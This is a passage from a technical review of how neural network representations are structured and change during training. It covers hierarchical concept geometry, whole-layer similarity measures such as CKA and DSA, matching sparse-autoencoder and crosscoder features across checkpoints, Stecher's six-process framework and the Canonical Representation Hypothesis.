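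Park, the original paper's first author, replied with new controls. With a randomly chosen parent, the cosine was far from 0, so high dimension alone can't explain the right angles. Shuffling the vectors among the words did preserve the right angles, because every word in the child category is also in the parent category, just as a is in both lant and blegg. Park and colleagues then drew a separate 70 per cent of the words for each category, so some of the child's words were no longer among the parent's. The real vectors were still at right angles, but the shuffled ones had cosines around −0.2.

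This is a good answer for the angle between parent and child. It doesn't help much with the original paper's finding that sibling categories form the corners of a triangle, a tetrahedron or a higher-dimensional equivalent, because almost any few points in a 2,048-dimensional space do that. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) reports that languages within a family form such shapes in several models, roughly perpendicular to the family's direction. These shapes are weak evidence for the same reason, and the angles need the controls that Park added.

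A different challenge accepts that the geometry is real and disputes its cause. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, start from the observation that words close together in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text. Take bird, fish, flower and tree, and suppose each word has an association score of 1 with itself, 0.5 with its sibling and 0.2 with the words on the other branch:

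| | Bird | Fish | Flower | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Fish | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Flower | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Tree | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

An eigenvector of this table is a pattern that multiplication by the table only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scale factor. The pattern (1, 1, −1, −1), which separates animals from plants, has an eigenvalue of 1.1. The pattern (1, −1, 0, 0), which separates birds from fish, has an eigenvalue of 0.5. Word2vec, an older method that learns word vectors from co-occurrence, in effect builds them from the patterns with the largest eigenvalues, so broad distinctions account for more of the variance than fine ones. Nava and Wyart prove this ordering for binary trees in which association falls steadily with distance. The size ordering doesn't by itself determine which distinctions a network learns first.

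The prediction held for word2vec vectors across many WordNet subtrees, and for Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors, with or without whitening. Nava and Wyart then ran the parent-and-child test, including the separate 70 per cent samples, on artificial vectors built only from a fitted co-occurrence curve. The angles were again close to 90 degrees, though not exactly. So the geometry can arise without any mechanism specific to hierarchies. They also conclude that function doesn't drive the geometry, which is harder to establish, because a pattern that co-occurrence alone can produce in simple vectors could still have other causes in a transformer. They acknowledge that their theory doesn't yet cover how transformers train.

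### Hierarchy inside the network

Unembedding vectors belong to single tokens, so they can't show how a model represents Babe Ruth, whose name takes several tokens, or what happens in earlier layers. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) studied both in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*. From prompts such as "Osaka is part of", they estimated a linear map from the model's activation for the child concept (here, Osaka) to its representation of the parent. They fitted a separate map for each subject area and level of the tree, then tested it on branches not used to fit it. For locations, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa.

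In Llama 3.1 8B, the method chose the correct parent in 52 per cent of cases for research topics and 93 per cent for organisations, with the other areas in between. After activations were edited, for example by subtracting a "part of France" direction from the activation for Paris and adding "part of Germany", the model preferred the new parent in 35 to 67 per cent of cases, depending on the area. These edits are better evidence than angles that the model uses these directions, though the tests covered only facts the model already answered correctly.

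The results don't form a consistent tree. The method correctly placed "dolphin" under Cetacea, the group of whales and dolphins, but at the next level up it placed it under "fish" rather than "mammal", which couldn't happen if the categories were properly nested. Some of these hierarchies also aren't about generality. Cairo is part of Africa, but "Africa" isn't a more general concept than "Cairo" in the way that "animal" is more general than "dog".

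### Invariance, usefulness and depth

A representation is invariant to a change in the input if the change barely affects it. The effect must be measured relative to how much the representation differs between unrelated inputs, because otherwise a representation that is the same for every input would count as perfectly invariant. For example, if shifting a photograph slightly moves its activation vector by 0.2, and the vectors of two unrelated photographs are 4 apart on average, the movement is only 5 per cent of that average distance.

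Strong invariance can make a representation less useful for other tasks. Suppose an image classifier sends every dog to the point (1, 0) and every cat to (0, 1). Its representation is ideal for telling dogs from cats, but it discards breed, pose and lighting, so no readout can recover the breed from it. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues found a milder loss of information in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (2021). Several training losses gave better accuracy than the standard one on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but they also separated the ImageNet classes more sharply, and the resulting features were less useful on other datasets when the network was frozen. The networks differed noticeably only in their last few layers, and the choice of loss mattered little when the whole network was trained further on the new task.

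*How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2014) describes the classic experiment on whether features learned for one task are useful for another. The researchers split the ImageNet classes into two halves and trained an eight-layer network on one half. Then they copied its first few layers into a new network, froze them, and trained the remaining layers on the other half. The first two layers transferred with almost no loss of accuracy, but later layers did worse. As a control, they also copied layers from a network trained on the same half of the classes as the new one. Accuracy still fell when they cut the network in the middle, because neighbouring layers had adapted to each other and the new upper layers couldn't relearn that adaptation. A poor transfer score therefore doesn't always mean that a layer's features are specific to one task.

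People often summarise this result as "early layers are general and late layers are specific", but they also often say that networks become more abstract with depth. Both can be true because they use different senses of generality, neither of which is defined by depth. An edge detector in an early layer is useful for almost any visual task, but it responds to one small patch of the image and stops responding if the edge moves. A dog detector in a late layer still responds when the dog moves, and "dog" has a clear place in a category tree, but the detector is of little help in reading X-rays.

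Language models don't follow the image classifiers' pattern closely. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) compared layers on 32 text tasks and found that middle layers often gave more useful representations than the last one. The breadth of a feature's firing set doesn't correspond to layer depth either. In Pythia-160M, the sentence-opener feature is at layer 8, and the narrower features listed directly under it are at layers 2, 5 and 8.

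## When two checkpoints contain the same representation

To say that a feature appeared, persisted or disappeared during training, researchers need a rule for deciding when features at two checkpoints are the same. The network doesn't label its features, and training changes the weights that produce them. There are four obvious rules.

| Criterion | Two features are the same if | How to check |
|---|---|---|
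| Unit | The same neuron carries both | Compare neuron 7 with neuron 7 |
| Direction | They point the same way in activation space | Take the cosine between the two vectors |
| Firing pattern | They are active on the same inputs | Correlate their activations on a fixed sample |
| Effect | They influence the output in the same way | Ablate each in its own network and compare the results |

### A layer that rotates

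Take a layer h = Wx whose output goes to a next layer y = Vh. Let R be a rotation, and suppose that between two checkpoints W becomes RW while V becomes VRᵀ. Rotating forwards and then backwards changes nothing (RᵀR is the identity), so

VRᵀRWx = VWx

and every output stays the same. Suppose that a dog's activation vector is (1, 0), a cat's is (0, 1), and the next layer detects dogs with the vector (1, 0). A quarter turn moves the dog to (0, 1) and the cat to (−1, 0). The next layer's dog detector also turns, to (0, 1).

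The dog feature is gone by the unit criterion, because neuron 1 no longer responds to dogs. It is also gone by the direction criterion, because the cosine between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is 0. But its firing pattern has persisted, because the inner product with the dog direction is still 1 for dogs and 0 for cats. Its effect has persisted too, because ablating the feature lowers the dog output by 1 at both checkpoints.

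Real networks don't allow every rotation. If each neuron sets negative values to zero, rotating the vector before that step gives a different result from rotating it afterwards. But transformers do allow other changes that leave the output the same. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) describe one in *Learning to Read Out*. In its last step, a language model multiplies each coordinate of the final activation vector by a learned gain. It then computes each token's logit as the inner product of the result with that token's unembedding vector (the unembedding vectors are together called the readout). If one coordinate's gain grows fourfold and that coordinate of every unembedding vector shrinks to a quarter, no logit changes. For example, if the activation vector after the gain is (2, 3), the unembedding vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) give logits of 5 and −1. After the change, (8, 3) gives the same logits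 with (0.25, 1) and (0.25, −1). The two unembedding vectors were perpendicular and now have a cosine of −0.88.

In trained models, too, a feature's direction can change a lot while its firing pattern stays similar. Stecher and colleagues followed 51 long-lived features in Pythia-160M. At step 1,000 the features' firing patterns already correlated strongly with their final ones, but their decoder directions had almost nothing in common with the final directions. Some of this contrast comes from the method, which tracked features by their firing patterns and so selected the ones whose patterns were stable.

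They then put the step-1,000 directions of these features into the final network. The loss rose by 0.96 nats, about as much as when they ablated the features (0.90). They take this to mean that most of the features' importance comes from how their directions changed later. But the loss would also rise if the features and the later layers had rotated together. The old directions would then no longer work, even if each feature did the same job throughout.

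### One hidden state, two answers

A feature can also keep its firing pattern while its effect changes. He and colleagues gave Pythia-1B the prompt "The keys to the cabinet" at step 1,000. With the readout from that checkpoint, the final activation vector favoured "is". With the readout from the end of training, the same vector favoured "are". If h is the activation vector and w is a token's readout vector, the token's logit changes between two checkpoints by

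Δℓ = Δh·w + h·Δw + Δh·Δw

The output alone doesn't show which of these terms is responsible. In Pythia-6.9B, a linear probe classified the subject as singular or plural almost perfectly by step 512, while the model's choice of verb was still at chance. No readout from another intermediate checkpoint did better. Probes given only the words of the prompt stayed near chance, so the probe hadn't just learned which nouns were plural. Dating the representation of grammatical number by the model's answers therefore places it too late.

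The rotation problem also affects tests that swap readouts between checkpoints. On step-1,000 activations from Pythia-1B, the final readout raised accuracy on verb agreement from 80 to 92.5 per cent. But when He and colleagues rotated the final readout to match the step-1,000 readout as closely as possible before applying it, accuracy was only 57 per cent. For next-token prediction, however, readouts from later checkpoints still had an advantage on early activations after the same kind of rotation. Without rotation, the step-1,000 readout had 1.5 nats less loss on step-256 activations than the step-256 readout did.

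An experiment by He and colleagues gives better evidence that the readout's own learning affects the timing. They trained small models, with 31 million weights, that differed only in how fast the readout learned. The decoder norms of the readout's features typically peaked at step 128 with a quarter of the normal learning rate, at step 64 with the normal rate and at step 32 with four times that rate. When the readout learned faster, the models' outputs also caught up sooner with what probes could decode. Final losses differed by no more than 0.06 nats. Each model was trained only once. The effect may also be weaker in larger models, because the readout makes up about 42 per cent of the weights in models this small but about 10 per cent in Pythia-1B.

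### Comparing whole layers

Comparing all of a layer's activations at once avoids having to match individual features. Let X and Y be matrices of the layer's activations at two checkpoints, with one row per input, one column per neuron, and each column's average subtracted.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, computes the distance between every pair of inputs in X, does the same in Y, and correlates the two lists of distances. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), in its linear form, is

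CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Procrustes analysis finds the rotation R that makes ‖X − YR‖ as small as possible, usually after scaling both tables to the same size, and reports the distance that remains.

All three ignore rotations, so they would count the rotated layer above as unchanged. CKA and the usual forms of RSA and Procrustes also ignore a change in overall scale. Their scores do change when some coordinates are stretched more than others, as in the example with the gains. They don't measure what later layers do with the activations, and a single score for a layer doesn't show which feature has changed.

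The features with the most variance dominate these scores. Suppose that a layer represents "animal or vehicle" as 3 or −3 on one axis and an independent feature, such as "indoors or outdoors", as 1 or −1 on another. Between two checkpoints, the network discards the second feature and puts an unrelated one of the same size in its place. With N inputs, the only nonzero entry of XᵀY is 9N, from the shared feature, while XᵀX and YᵀY each have the entries 9N and N. This gives

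CKA = 81 / (81 + 1) = 0.99

The layer has lost one of its two features and gained a new one, but CKA has fallen by only 0.01. If the features had equal variance, CKA would be 0.5.

Variance is more of a problem because it often doesn't reflect how much a network uses a feature. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to output two independent features of a string of 32 binary digits. The easy feature was the value of one digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The networks learned to output both perfectly, but the easy feature occupied far more of the variance in the last hidden layer. Its share kept growing long after the networks had learned it, and grew fastest while they were learning the hard one. Someone comparing checkpoints from that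 period would see a large change in the representation of a feature the network had already learned.

Learning order explains part of the gap in variance between easy and hard features. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the networks on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated. Networks can also build a hard feature from intermediate results in several ways. The gap disappeared when the networks learned the hard feature first and the analysis counted every pattern of the four relevant digits as part of that feature. Features present in 10 per cent of the examples also took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in half of them.

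This bias distorts similarity scores. Under RSA, two networks that both computed sum-type features scored as less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy features. But the bias isn't universal. In one image task, residual networks (which add each block's input to its output) gave shape more variance than colour, although they learned colour first. Some networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, slightly favoured the hard feature. Assuming that simple features are always inflated therefore can't correct for the bias.

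A whole-layer comparison can still show that changes in representations are related to performance. In *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) used RSA on small transformers learning an artificial language. They found that changes in the representations between checkpoints correlated with changes in performance, but the correlation doesn't identify the features responsible.

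### Comparing how activity unfolds

Recurrent networks process their input over many time steps and feed their activations back into themselves, so their representations are paths through activation space. Two networks could trace the same circle at different speeds, for example. Dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) compares the rules that move the activity along such paths. It combines the activations at each moment with those from earlier moments into a long vector z, then fits a matrix A that predicts the next vector from the current one:

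z(t + 1) ≈ A z(t)

The method then compares the matrices of two networks, allowing for a rotation.

Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Similarity Analysis Can Identify Compositional Dynamics Developing in RNNs*, tested this on a task made up of simpler ones, such as remembering a choice during a delay and choosing the weaker of two signals. Driscoll and colleagues had shown that recurrent networks solve such tasks by combining the dynamics of the subtasks. Guilhot and colleagues trained reference networks freely on the full task, pretrained others on some or all of the subtasks, and left another group untrained. If a measure detects the shared dynamics, measured similarity to the reference networks should be lowest for the untrained networks, higher for the partly pretrained ones, and highest for the fully pretrained ones.

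With 72 networks in each group, DSA gave this order, but CKA and Procrustes did not. DSA was also the only measure whose dissimilarity scores rose with differences in accuracy, although it explained just 12 per cent of the variation in those differences. It did not distinguish between different degrees of partial overlap in training. DSA had only a slight advantage in a simpler test on simulated paths with added noise, so the researchers don't know why the other measures failed here. The result is a good reason not to treat an unchanged CKA score as evidence that nothing has developed. It doesn't show that DSA would help with a layer that processes each image in one pass, where activity has no path through time to compare.

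### Matching features between dictionaries

Sparse autoencoders make it possible to follow individual features, but two dictionaries trained separately have no common numbering, and even on the same activations they learn partly different entries. Stecher and colleagues trained a separate dictionary for each layer at each of seven checkpoints and matched the entries afterwards, in four steps:

1. Run the same 20,000 tokens through both checkpoints and record when each feature fires and how strongly.
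2. Compute the correlation r between every feature at the earlier checkpoint and every feature at the later one.
3. Pair the features one to one so that the sum of the correlations is as large as possible.
4. Keep only pairs with r of at least 0.5. An unmatched feature at the later checkpoint counts as born, and an unmatched feature at the earlier one as dead.

Choosing all the one-to-one pairs jointly to maximize their total correlation can give a different result from matching the best pair first. Suppose early feature a has correlations of 0.9 and 0.8 with later features c and d, while early feature b has correlations of 0.7 and 0.1 with them. Matching a with c first leaves only d for b, and their correlation of 0.1 is too low to count as a match. Joint matching pairs a with d and b with c, which raises the total from 1.0 to 1.5, so both early features count as preserved.

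The method can also produce false births, where it reports a new feature even if the network hasn't changed. Say a dog feature fires on 1,000 of the 20,000 tokens, and the later dictionary replaces it with two entries that fire on 600 and 400 of those tokens. If all the features fire with equal strength, the two entries' correlations with the original are 0.77 and 0.62. Both pass the threshold, but only one can be matched with the dog feature, so the other counts as newly born.

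Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, start each checkpoint's dictionary from the weights of the previous checkpoint's dictionary, so entry 300 in one descends from entry 300 in the one before. Further training can still move an entry to a different direction and a different set of tokens, so researchers need to compare its firing pattern with its predecessor's before treating the two as the same feature.

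### Crosscoders

A crosscoder learns one dictionary for several checkpoints at once. In the version described by Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, the activations xᶜ of the same token at every checkpoint c jointly determine a single list of feature strengths, f:

f = ReLU(Σ W_encᶜ xᶜ + b_enc)

x̂ᶜ = W_decᶜ f + b_decᶜ

The sum runs over checkpoints, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each checkpoint has its own decoder, so a feature i can have a different decoder vector dᵢᶜ at each one. Training minimises

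L = Σ ‖xᶜ − x̂ᶜ‖² + Σ fᵢ ‖dᵢᶜ‖

where the first sum is over checkpoints and the second over both checkpoints and features. The second sum is the sparsity penalty, which discourages the use of many features. To see where a feature belongs, researchers compute its relative decoder norm, ‖dᵢ²‖ / (‖dᵢ¹‖ + ‖dᵢ²‖), where the superscripts number the checkpoints. A value near 0 means that the feature belongs to the earlier checkpoint, near 1 to the later one, and near 0.5 to both. Decoder vectors with lengths of 0.2 and 1.8 give 0.9.

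The crosscoder builds in the firing-pattern criterion by giving each feature one strength per token, shared by all checkpoints, while letting its direction differ between them. If a direction stayed the same but began to fire on different tokens, the crosscoder would need two features to represent it. Bayazit and colleagues also estimate how much ablating a feature would harm performance on a task at each checkpoint, then divide each estimate by the total across checkpoints. In Pythia-1B, a feature for the noun "woman" had shares of 0.55, 0.10 and 0.34 on a grammar task after 1, 4 and 286 billion training tokens. Someone who looked only at these shares might think the feature had nearly disappeared and then returned.

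### False births in crosscoders

The sparsity penalty can make an old feature look new. Suppose a feature contributes a vector of length s to the activation at some checkpoint, and the crosscoder reconstructs it with length g. For this feature alone, the loss is (s − g)² + g, which is smallest at g = s − 0.5, or at zero if s is below 0.5. If the feature's true length grows from 0.4 to 2 between two checkpoints, the reconstructed lengths are 0 and 1.5. Its relative decoder norm is then 1, the same as for a completely new feature, whereas the true lengths would give 0.83.

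The crosscoder can also split one feature into two entries, one for each checkpoint. The penalty adds up the decoder lengths, so it is the same for two separate entries as for a shared one. One entry then seems to disappear between checkpoints and the other to emerge, even though both fire on the same tokens.

Minder and colleagues (2025) found both errors in crosscoders that compared a language model before and after chat training. They detected the errors by measuring how well each supposedly new feature explained the older model's activations. They also replaced the penalty with a rule that keeps a fixed number of the strongest features per batch on average, so that splitting a feature uses two places instead of one.

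The crosscoders of He and colleagues use a penalty that levels off as a feature's contribution grows, which avoids most of the shrinkage. It also penalizes frequently active features disproportionately, so splitting a feature can incur a smaller penalty than sharing it. If q is how often a feature is active, averaged over tokens and checkpoints, its penalty is q(1 + q/0.01). A shared feature with q = 0.01 has a penalty of 0.02, while two entries that each cover half the checkpoints, with q = 0.005 each, have a total penalty of 0.015. This penalty alone doesn't rule out splitting, though the dictionary's limited size discourages it.

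### One dictionary or many

He et al. applied the crosscoder to weights instead of activations. Each readout vector belongs to the same token at every checkpoint, so the method needs no sample of text. They fitted one dictionary to 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and compared it with 32 dictionaries of the same width, each fitted to one checkpoint. At every checkpoint, the fractions of variance explained by the shared and separate dictionaries differed by at most 0.1. The shared dictionary had 1.9 to 3.5 per cent of its features active for each token, compared with 11 to 14 per cent for the separate ones.

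The shared dictionary needs a separate encoder and decoder for each checkpoint, so it isn't smaller overall. Although it reconstructed the weights well, replacing the final readout with its reconstruction raised the model's loss by 3.8 nats, mainly because the logits had the wrong scale. With the wider dictionary for Pythia-1B, the loss rose by only 0.23 nats. The main advantage of a shared dictionary is therefore the common numbering.

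To check that the dictionary hadn't just memorised the 32 checkpoints, He and colleagues tested it on eight others, using averages of the encoders and decoders from neighbouring checkpoints. It reconstructed them almost as well, but all eight were from step 10,000 or later, when the readout was changing slowly. The test therefore gives little evidence about the first 2,000 steps, when most of the change takes place.

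### The untrained network

An untrained network can have about as many active dictionary features as a partly trained one, so an active feature isn't evidence that the network has learned anything. In Pythia-160M, Stecher and colleagues found 3,327 active features across four layers at step 0 and 3,198 at step 1,000. They counted a feature as active if it fired on at least 0.5 per cent of the sampled tokens.

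Random weights still preserve a good deal of the input's structure, and a dictionary can detect it. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiment, a linear probe could read the easy feature from an untrained network with at least 98 per cent accuracy. The totals in Pythia are similar despite a great deal of turnover in the features. By Stecher and colleagues' matching, features born between step 0 and step 1,000 accounted for about 1.29 million firings, while features that died in that interval accounted for about 225,000.

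For probes, the remedy is to measure improvement over step 0. He et al. trained probes to recognise 35 WordNet categories, such as nouns for animals, from Pythia-160M's readout vectors. They counted a category as learned only if accuracy was at least 55 per cent, and at least 5 percentage points above the step-0 score, for three successive checkpoints. All 35 categories met this standard by step 1,000. Median accuracy rose from 50 per cent (chance level) to 87 per cent by the end of training.

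Crosscoders can't be corrected so simply, because the untrained checkpoint influences the dictionary itself. In He and colleagues' main dictionary for Pythia-1B, 24 per cent of features peaked early and then decayed. When they fitted a dictionary only to checkpoints from step 256 onwards, only 0.02 per cent did. Some of the missing features may have been real but vanished before step 256, too early for the second dictionary to capture them. Others may only have described the random starting weights. Nine of the 32 original checkpoints came from the first 128 steps, and the method scaled the weights at each checkpoint to the same overall size, so these nine made up more than a quarter of the data. Repeating the analysis on models with different random starting weights would help separate the two explanations, because features learned from the text should recur across runs.

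## Frameworks for describing representational change

Matching features across checkpoints can show that a dog feature has appeared, but not what kind of change produced it. The new feature could be a combination of older ones, a narrower version of a broader one, or unrelated to anything before it. Stecher proposed a vocabulary for such changes in a paper presented at a workshop in November 2024 and published by Springer in 2026. Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks*, instead looked for equations that a layer's activations, weights and gradients satisfy after training, whatever the layer represents.

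### Six processes

Stecher describes every change with a template made of an input structure, an output structure and a mechanism that turns the first into the second. A structure is the collection of representations a network has at a given point, arranged by their constituents and by how general they are. The description of the mechanism has to explain causally how the learning rule and the training data produced the output structure.

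Six processes describe how a representation changes, from before training to its removal. Stecher draws them as diagrams, but they are easy to write as operations on sets of constituents, where ∪ joins two sets, ∩ keeps only their shared members, and ∖ removes the second set's members from the first.

| Phase | Process | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innate | Integration of abstract primitives | Nothing | AGENCY, CAUSATION, SPATIALITY |
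| Innate | Integration of perceptual primitives | Nothing | CONTRAST, DEPTH, YELLOW |
| Form and change | Assembly | FUR and BARKS, unrelated | DOG = {FUR} ∪ {BARKS} |
| Form and change | Abstraction | DOG = {BACKBONE, BARKS}, CAT = {BACKBONE, MEOWS} | VERTEBRATE = DOG ∩ CAT = {BACKBONE} |
| Form and change | Differentiation | AGENT = {GOAL, MOVES} | DOG = AGENT ∪ {BARKS} |
| Decay | Deletion | DOG = {FUR, BARKS} | DOG ∖ {FUR} = {BARKS}, or no DOG at all |

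Assembly, abstraction and differentiation add a new representation and keep the old ones. Some deletions differ from abstraction only in this respect. For example, deleting BARKS from DOG, {GOAL, MOVES, BARKS}, leaves {GOAL, MOVES}, the same set as AGENT. Abstraction would produce the same set but also keep DOG.

### Roots in developmental psychology

Stecher drew the processes from a review of research on human minds, animal minds and AI. The two innate processes reflect the dispute between nativists, who think a mind needs rich inborn structure, and empiricists, who think it learns nearly everything from experience. Stecher follows the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus in taking a middle position, that all networks start with some structure but differ in how much.

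The other processes reflect a debate about learning. In *Perceptual learning* (1955), the psychologists James and Eleanor Gibson contrasted enrichment with specificity. In Stecher's version of enrichment theory, a learner starts with perceptual primitives, such as edge detectors, and builds more abstract representations from them. In specificity theory, the learner starts with abstract primitives and derives more specific representations. The psychologist Jean Mandler, whom Stecher cites, concluded from experiments that infants' early concepts are broad and crude and gain detail later. Stecher includes processes that run in both directions because psychologists regard them as intertwined, so the framework doesn't predict whether a network develops from general to specific or the other way round.

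The Gibsons themselves thought perceptual learning means picking up information that was in the stimulus all along, as when someone learns to tell two similar wines apart. This view doesn't need abstract primitives, and it fits neural networks rather well, since a transformer gives different activation vectors to any two prompts even before training.

Stecher treats innate processes, the structure that comes from a network's architecture, objective and learning rule, as a set of primitives. These fit less well, because an assumption built into an architecture isn't a representation. For example, a convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position in an image, so if a dog in the image moves, its activation pattern moves with it. This weight sharing constrains what the network can learn, but it carries no information about any particular image and has no constituents that the concept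 DOG could inherit.

Untrained networks also contain patterns that nobody designed. In Pythia-160M, Stecher and colleagues found that more than a third of their 51 long-lived features were already weakly active at step 0. These features came from random weights, and neither innate process describes them.

### Whether six processes are enough

Stecher claims that the six processes are complete, so that they can describe any development of a network's representations. The argument goes roughly like this:

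1. The constituents of the representations and their ranking from general to specific fully describe a network's representational state.
2. Every change is therefore a movement along the composition or hierarchy dimension.
3. The processes supply all the movements needed: assembly joins, abstraction moves up, differentiation moves down and deletion removes.
4. Some sequence of processes therefore leads from the initial primitives to any state.

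Stecher calls this "merely theoretical completeness" and leaves open whether it holds across architectures.

The last step is either false or trivial, depending on where new constituents come from. Joining sets and taking their overlap never produces a member that none of the original sets had, so a network that starts with GOAL, MOVES and FUR could never reach a representation containing BARKS. Stecher avoids this by letting training data supply new constituents. But if the data can supply any constituent, a network can reach every state by assembling each set directly and deleting whatever is left over. Abstraction and differentiation would then be unnecessary, although Stecher describes the list as minimal. They still help describe how a representation formed, but the argument only concerns which states a network can reach.

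The first premise is even weaker, because a set shows only whether a constituent is present, and networks also change in ways that leave every set the same.

Features can strengthen gradually, so a description in terms of sets has to place a feature's birth at an arbitrary point. He et al. track a feature's strength as its decoder norm at each step divided by its largest norm in training, and this might go from 0.1 to 0.3 to 1. The same problem arises when they sort features into types. One of their criteria for a persistent feature is a strength of at least 0.45 early, midway and late in training, so features with late strengths of 0.44 and 0.46 can get different labels. Stecher et al. adapted the list for their study of Pythia, dropping the two innate processes and adding one for features that become very broad. They left changes below their thresholds unlabelled and counted every newly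 active feature as assembled, whether or not they could identify its parts.

In this framework, whether rotation changes a concept depends on how its constituents are defined. Suppose neuron 2 takes over from neuron 1 in responding to dogs, and the next layer changes to match. If constituents are properties such as FUR and BARKS, the concept DOG has not changed. But Stecher also identifies constituents with the neurons active for them, and by that definition a new DOG has replaced the old one.

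Representations can also merge. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) studies recurrent networks that read a stream of binary digits and track whether the number of ones so far is odd. With enough training, they generalise perfectly to sequences of any length. The paper's theory is that the networks merge representations, in effect building a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Two states are enough for this task, so the network's separate states for 1, 100 and 111 can become one. This could count as abstraction followed by deletion in Stecher's framework, although abstraction adds a general representation alongside the specific ones, while a merger makes the specific ones the same.

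Comparing sets of features also misses changes in how the features overlap. For example, a layer might represent three features in two neurons, with their directions 120 degrees apart. When two of the features are active together, each reads out at half strength. If the network then drops the third feature and moves the other two to a right angle, both read out at full strength. Comparing the sets shows the loss of the third feature but not the improvement in the other two.

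### Two routes to the same DOG

Even when sets describe a change correctly, comparing the network before and after may not show which process occurred. Suppose a network has AGENT = {GOAL, MOVES} and a separate BARKS, and later also has DOG = {GOAL, MOVES, BARKS}. This is differentiation if the network refined AGENT by adding BARKS, and assembly if it joined the previously unrelated AGENT and BARKS. Stecher allows assembly to combine representations at any level of abstraction, so the definitions allow both readings.

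A single unit shows what information is missing. It takes input from GOAL, MOVES and BARKS, and the table gives its three weights.

| Route | Start | Halfway | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differentiation | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Assembly | (0, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1, 1) |

On the first route, the unit initially responds equally to all agents and only later responds more strongly to dogs, whereas on the second it does so from the start. A checkpoint halfway through training would distinguish the two, but it wouldn't show that the existing AGENT feature helped DOG to form. Testing that would require suppressing AGENT during training and checking whether DOG still forms.

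Stecher acknowledges that the template has a place for a causal mechanism but the paper describes only input and output structures. In the slides for the workshop talk, Stecher marked the mechanism as out of scope and told the audience not to expect a theory ready for empirical validation. The paper also contains no mathematical model, which Stecher considers an essential next step. It assumes that information takes some common form in all architectures, though Stecher concedes that what counts as a representation may differ between networks. Other approaches address parts of what is missing. For example, the mathematics of deep linear networks gives a mechanism for differentiation, and developmental interpretability looks for distinct stages in training.

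### The Canonical Representation Hypothesis

Ziyin and colleagues start from the mechanism instead. Their Canonical Representation Hypothesis concerns a layer h_b = Wh_a, where h_a is the layer's input vector and h_b is its output before any nonlinearity. The vectors g_a and g_b are the negative gradients of the loss with respect to h_a and h_b, so each points in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Three matrices summarise each side of the layer, where E is the average over the training set.

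| | Input side | Output side |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | H_a = E[h_a h_aᵀ] | H_b = E[h_b h_bᵀ] |
| Gradients | G_a = E[g_a g_aᵀ] | G_b = E[g_b g_bᵀ] |
| Weights | Z_a = WᵀW | Z_b = WWᵀ |

Each entry of H is the average product of two neurons' activations, so H shows in which directions the activations are largest. G shows to which directions the loss is most sensitive, and Z which directions the weights favour. The hypothesis is that training makes the three matrices on each side proportional to each other:

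H_a ∝ G_a ∝ Z_a and H_b ∝ G_b ∝ Z_b

There are three pairs on each side, which gives six relations.

For example, suppose h_a contains two independent features, "animal or vehicle" on one axis and "indoors or outdoors" on the other, each equal to 1 or −1. If the layer has to output both at the same size, W can be the identity matrix. If the errors on the two outputs are also independent and equally large, all six matrices are proportional to the identity, and the hypothesis holds exactly.

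Ziyin and colleagues attribute alignment to a balance between noisy gradients and weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. A gradient step on one example moves its h_b by η‖h_a‖²g_b, which is the formula from the first section applied to the training example itself. Because gradients vary between examples, these movements spread the activations out, mostly in directions where the gradients are large. Weight decay pulls them back in. When the two effects and the systematic part of learning balance,

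2γH_b = ηz²G_b + z(E[g_b h_bᵀ] + E[h_b g_bᵀ])

where γ is the strength of weight decay and z is the average squared length of h_a. The first term on the right comes from noise and the second from learning. If both W and WWᵀ have stopped changing on average, the learning term is proportional to WWᵀ, and all three output-side matrices are proportional to each other. A similar argument covers the input side.

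The proof works for any loss function and any architecture around the layer, but it assumes that training has reached a steady state and that h_a and g_b have roughly the same length for every example.

If all six relations hold exactly, the activations are equally large in every direction the layer uses and zero in all others. The layer has discarded everything that doesn't affect the loss, and its weights only rotate and rescale what remains. Ziyin and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to neural collapse for a classifier that fits its training data perfectly and meets a further condition on the gradients. In neural collapse, all images of a class get the same activation vector just before the output, as in the classifier described earlier that maps every dog to (1, 0).

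### When alignment breaks

Exact alignment is unlikely in most layers because it would require the weight updates to stop fluctuating, which training on small batches normally prevents, especially in early layers. But Ziyin and colleagues prove that if at least one relation holds on each side, the matrices are still related by powers within some subspace. Any positive exponents must then lie between 1/3 and 3, and negative exponents are also possible. They call this broader claim the Polynomial Alignment Hypothesis.

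The two-feature layer can illustrate a negative exponent. Let "animal or vehicle" now be 3 or −3, and leave the other feature at 1 or −1. To output both at the same size, W has to shrink the first to a third. Writing only the diagonal entries, since the others are zero,

H_a = (9, 1), Z_a = (1/9, 1)

If the output errors are still equally large, G_a is also proportional to (1/9, 1). H_a is therefore proportional to the inverse of the other two, and the loss is least sensitive to the direction with the largest activations.

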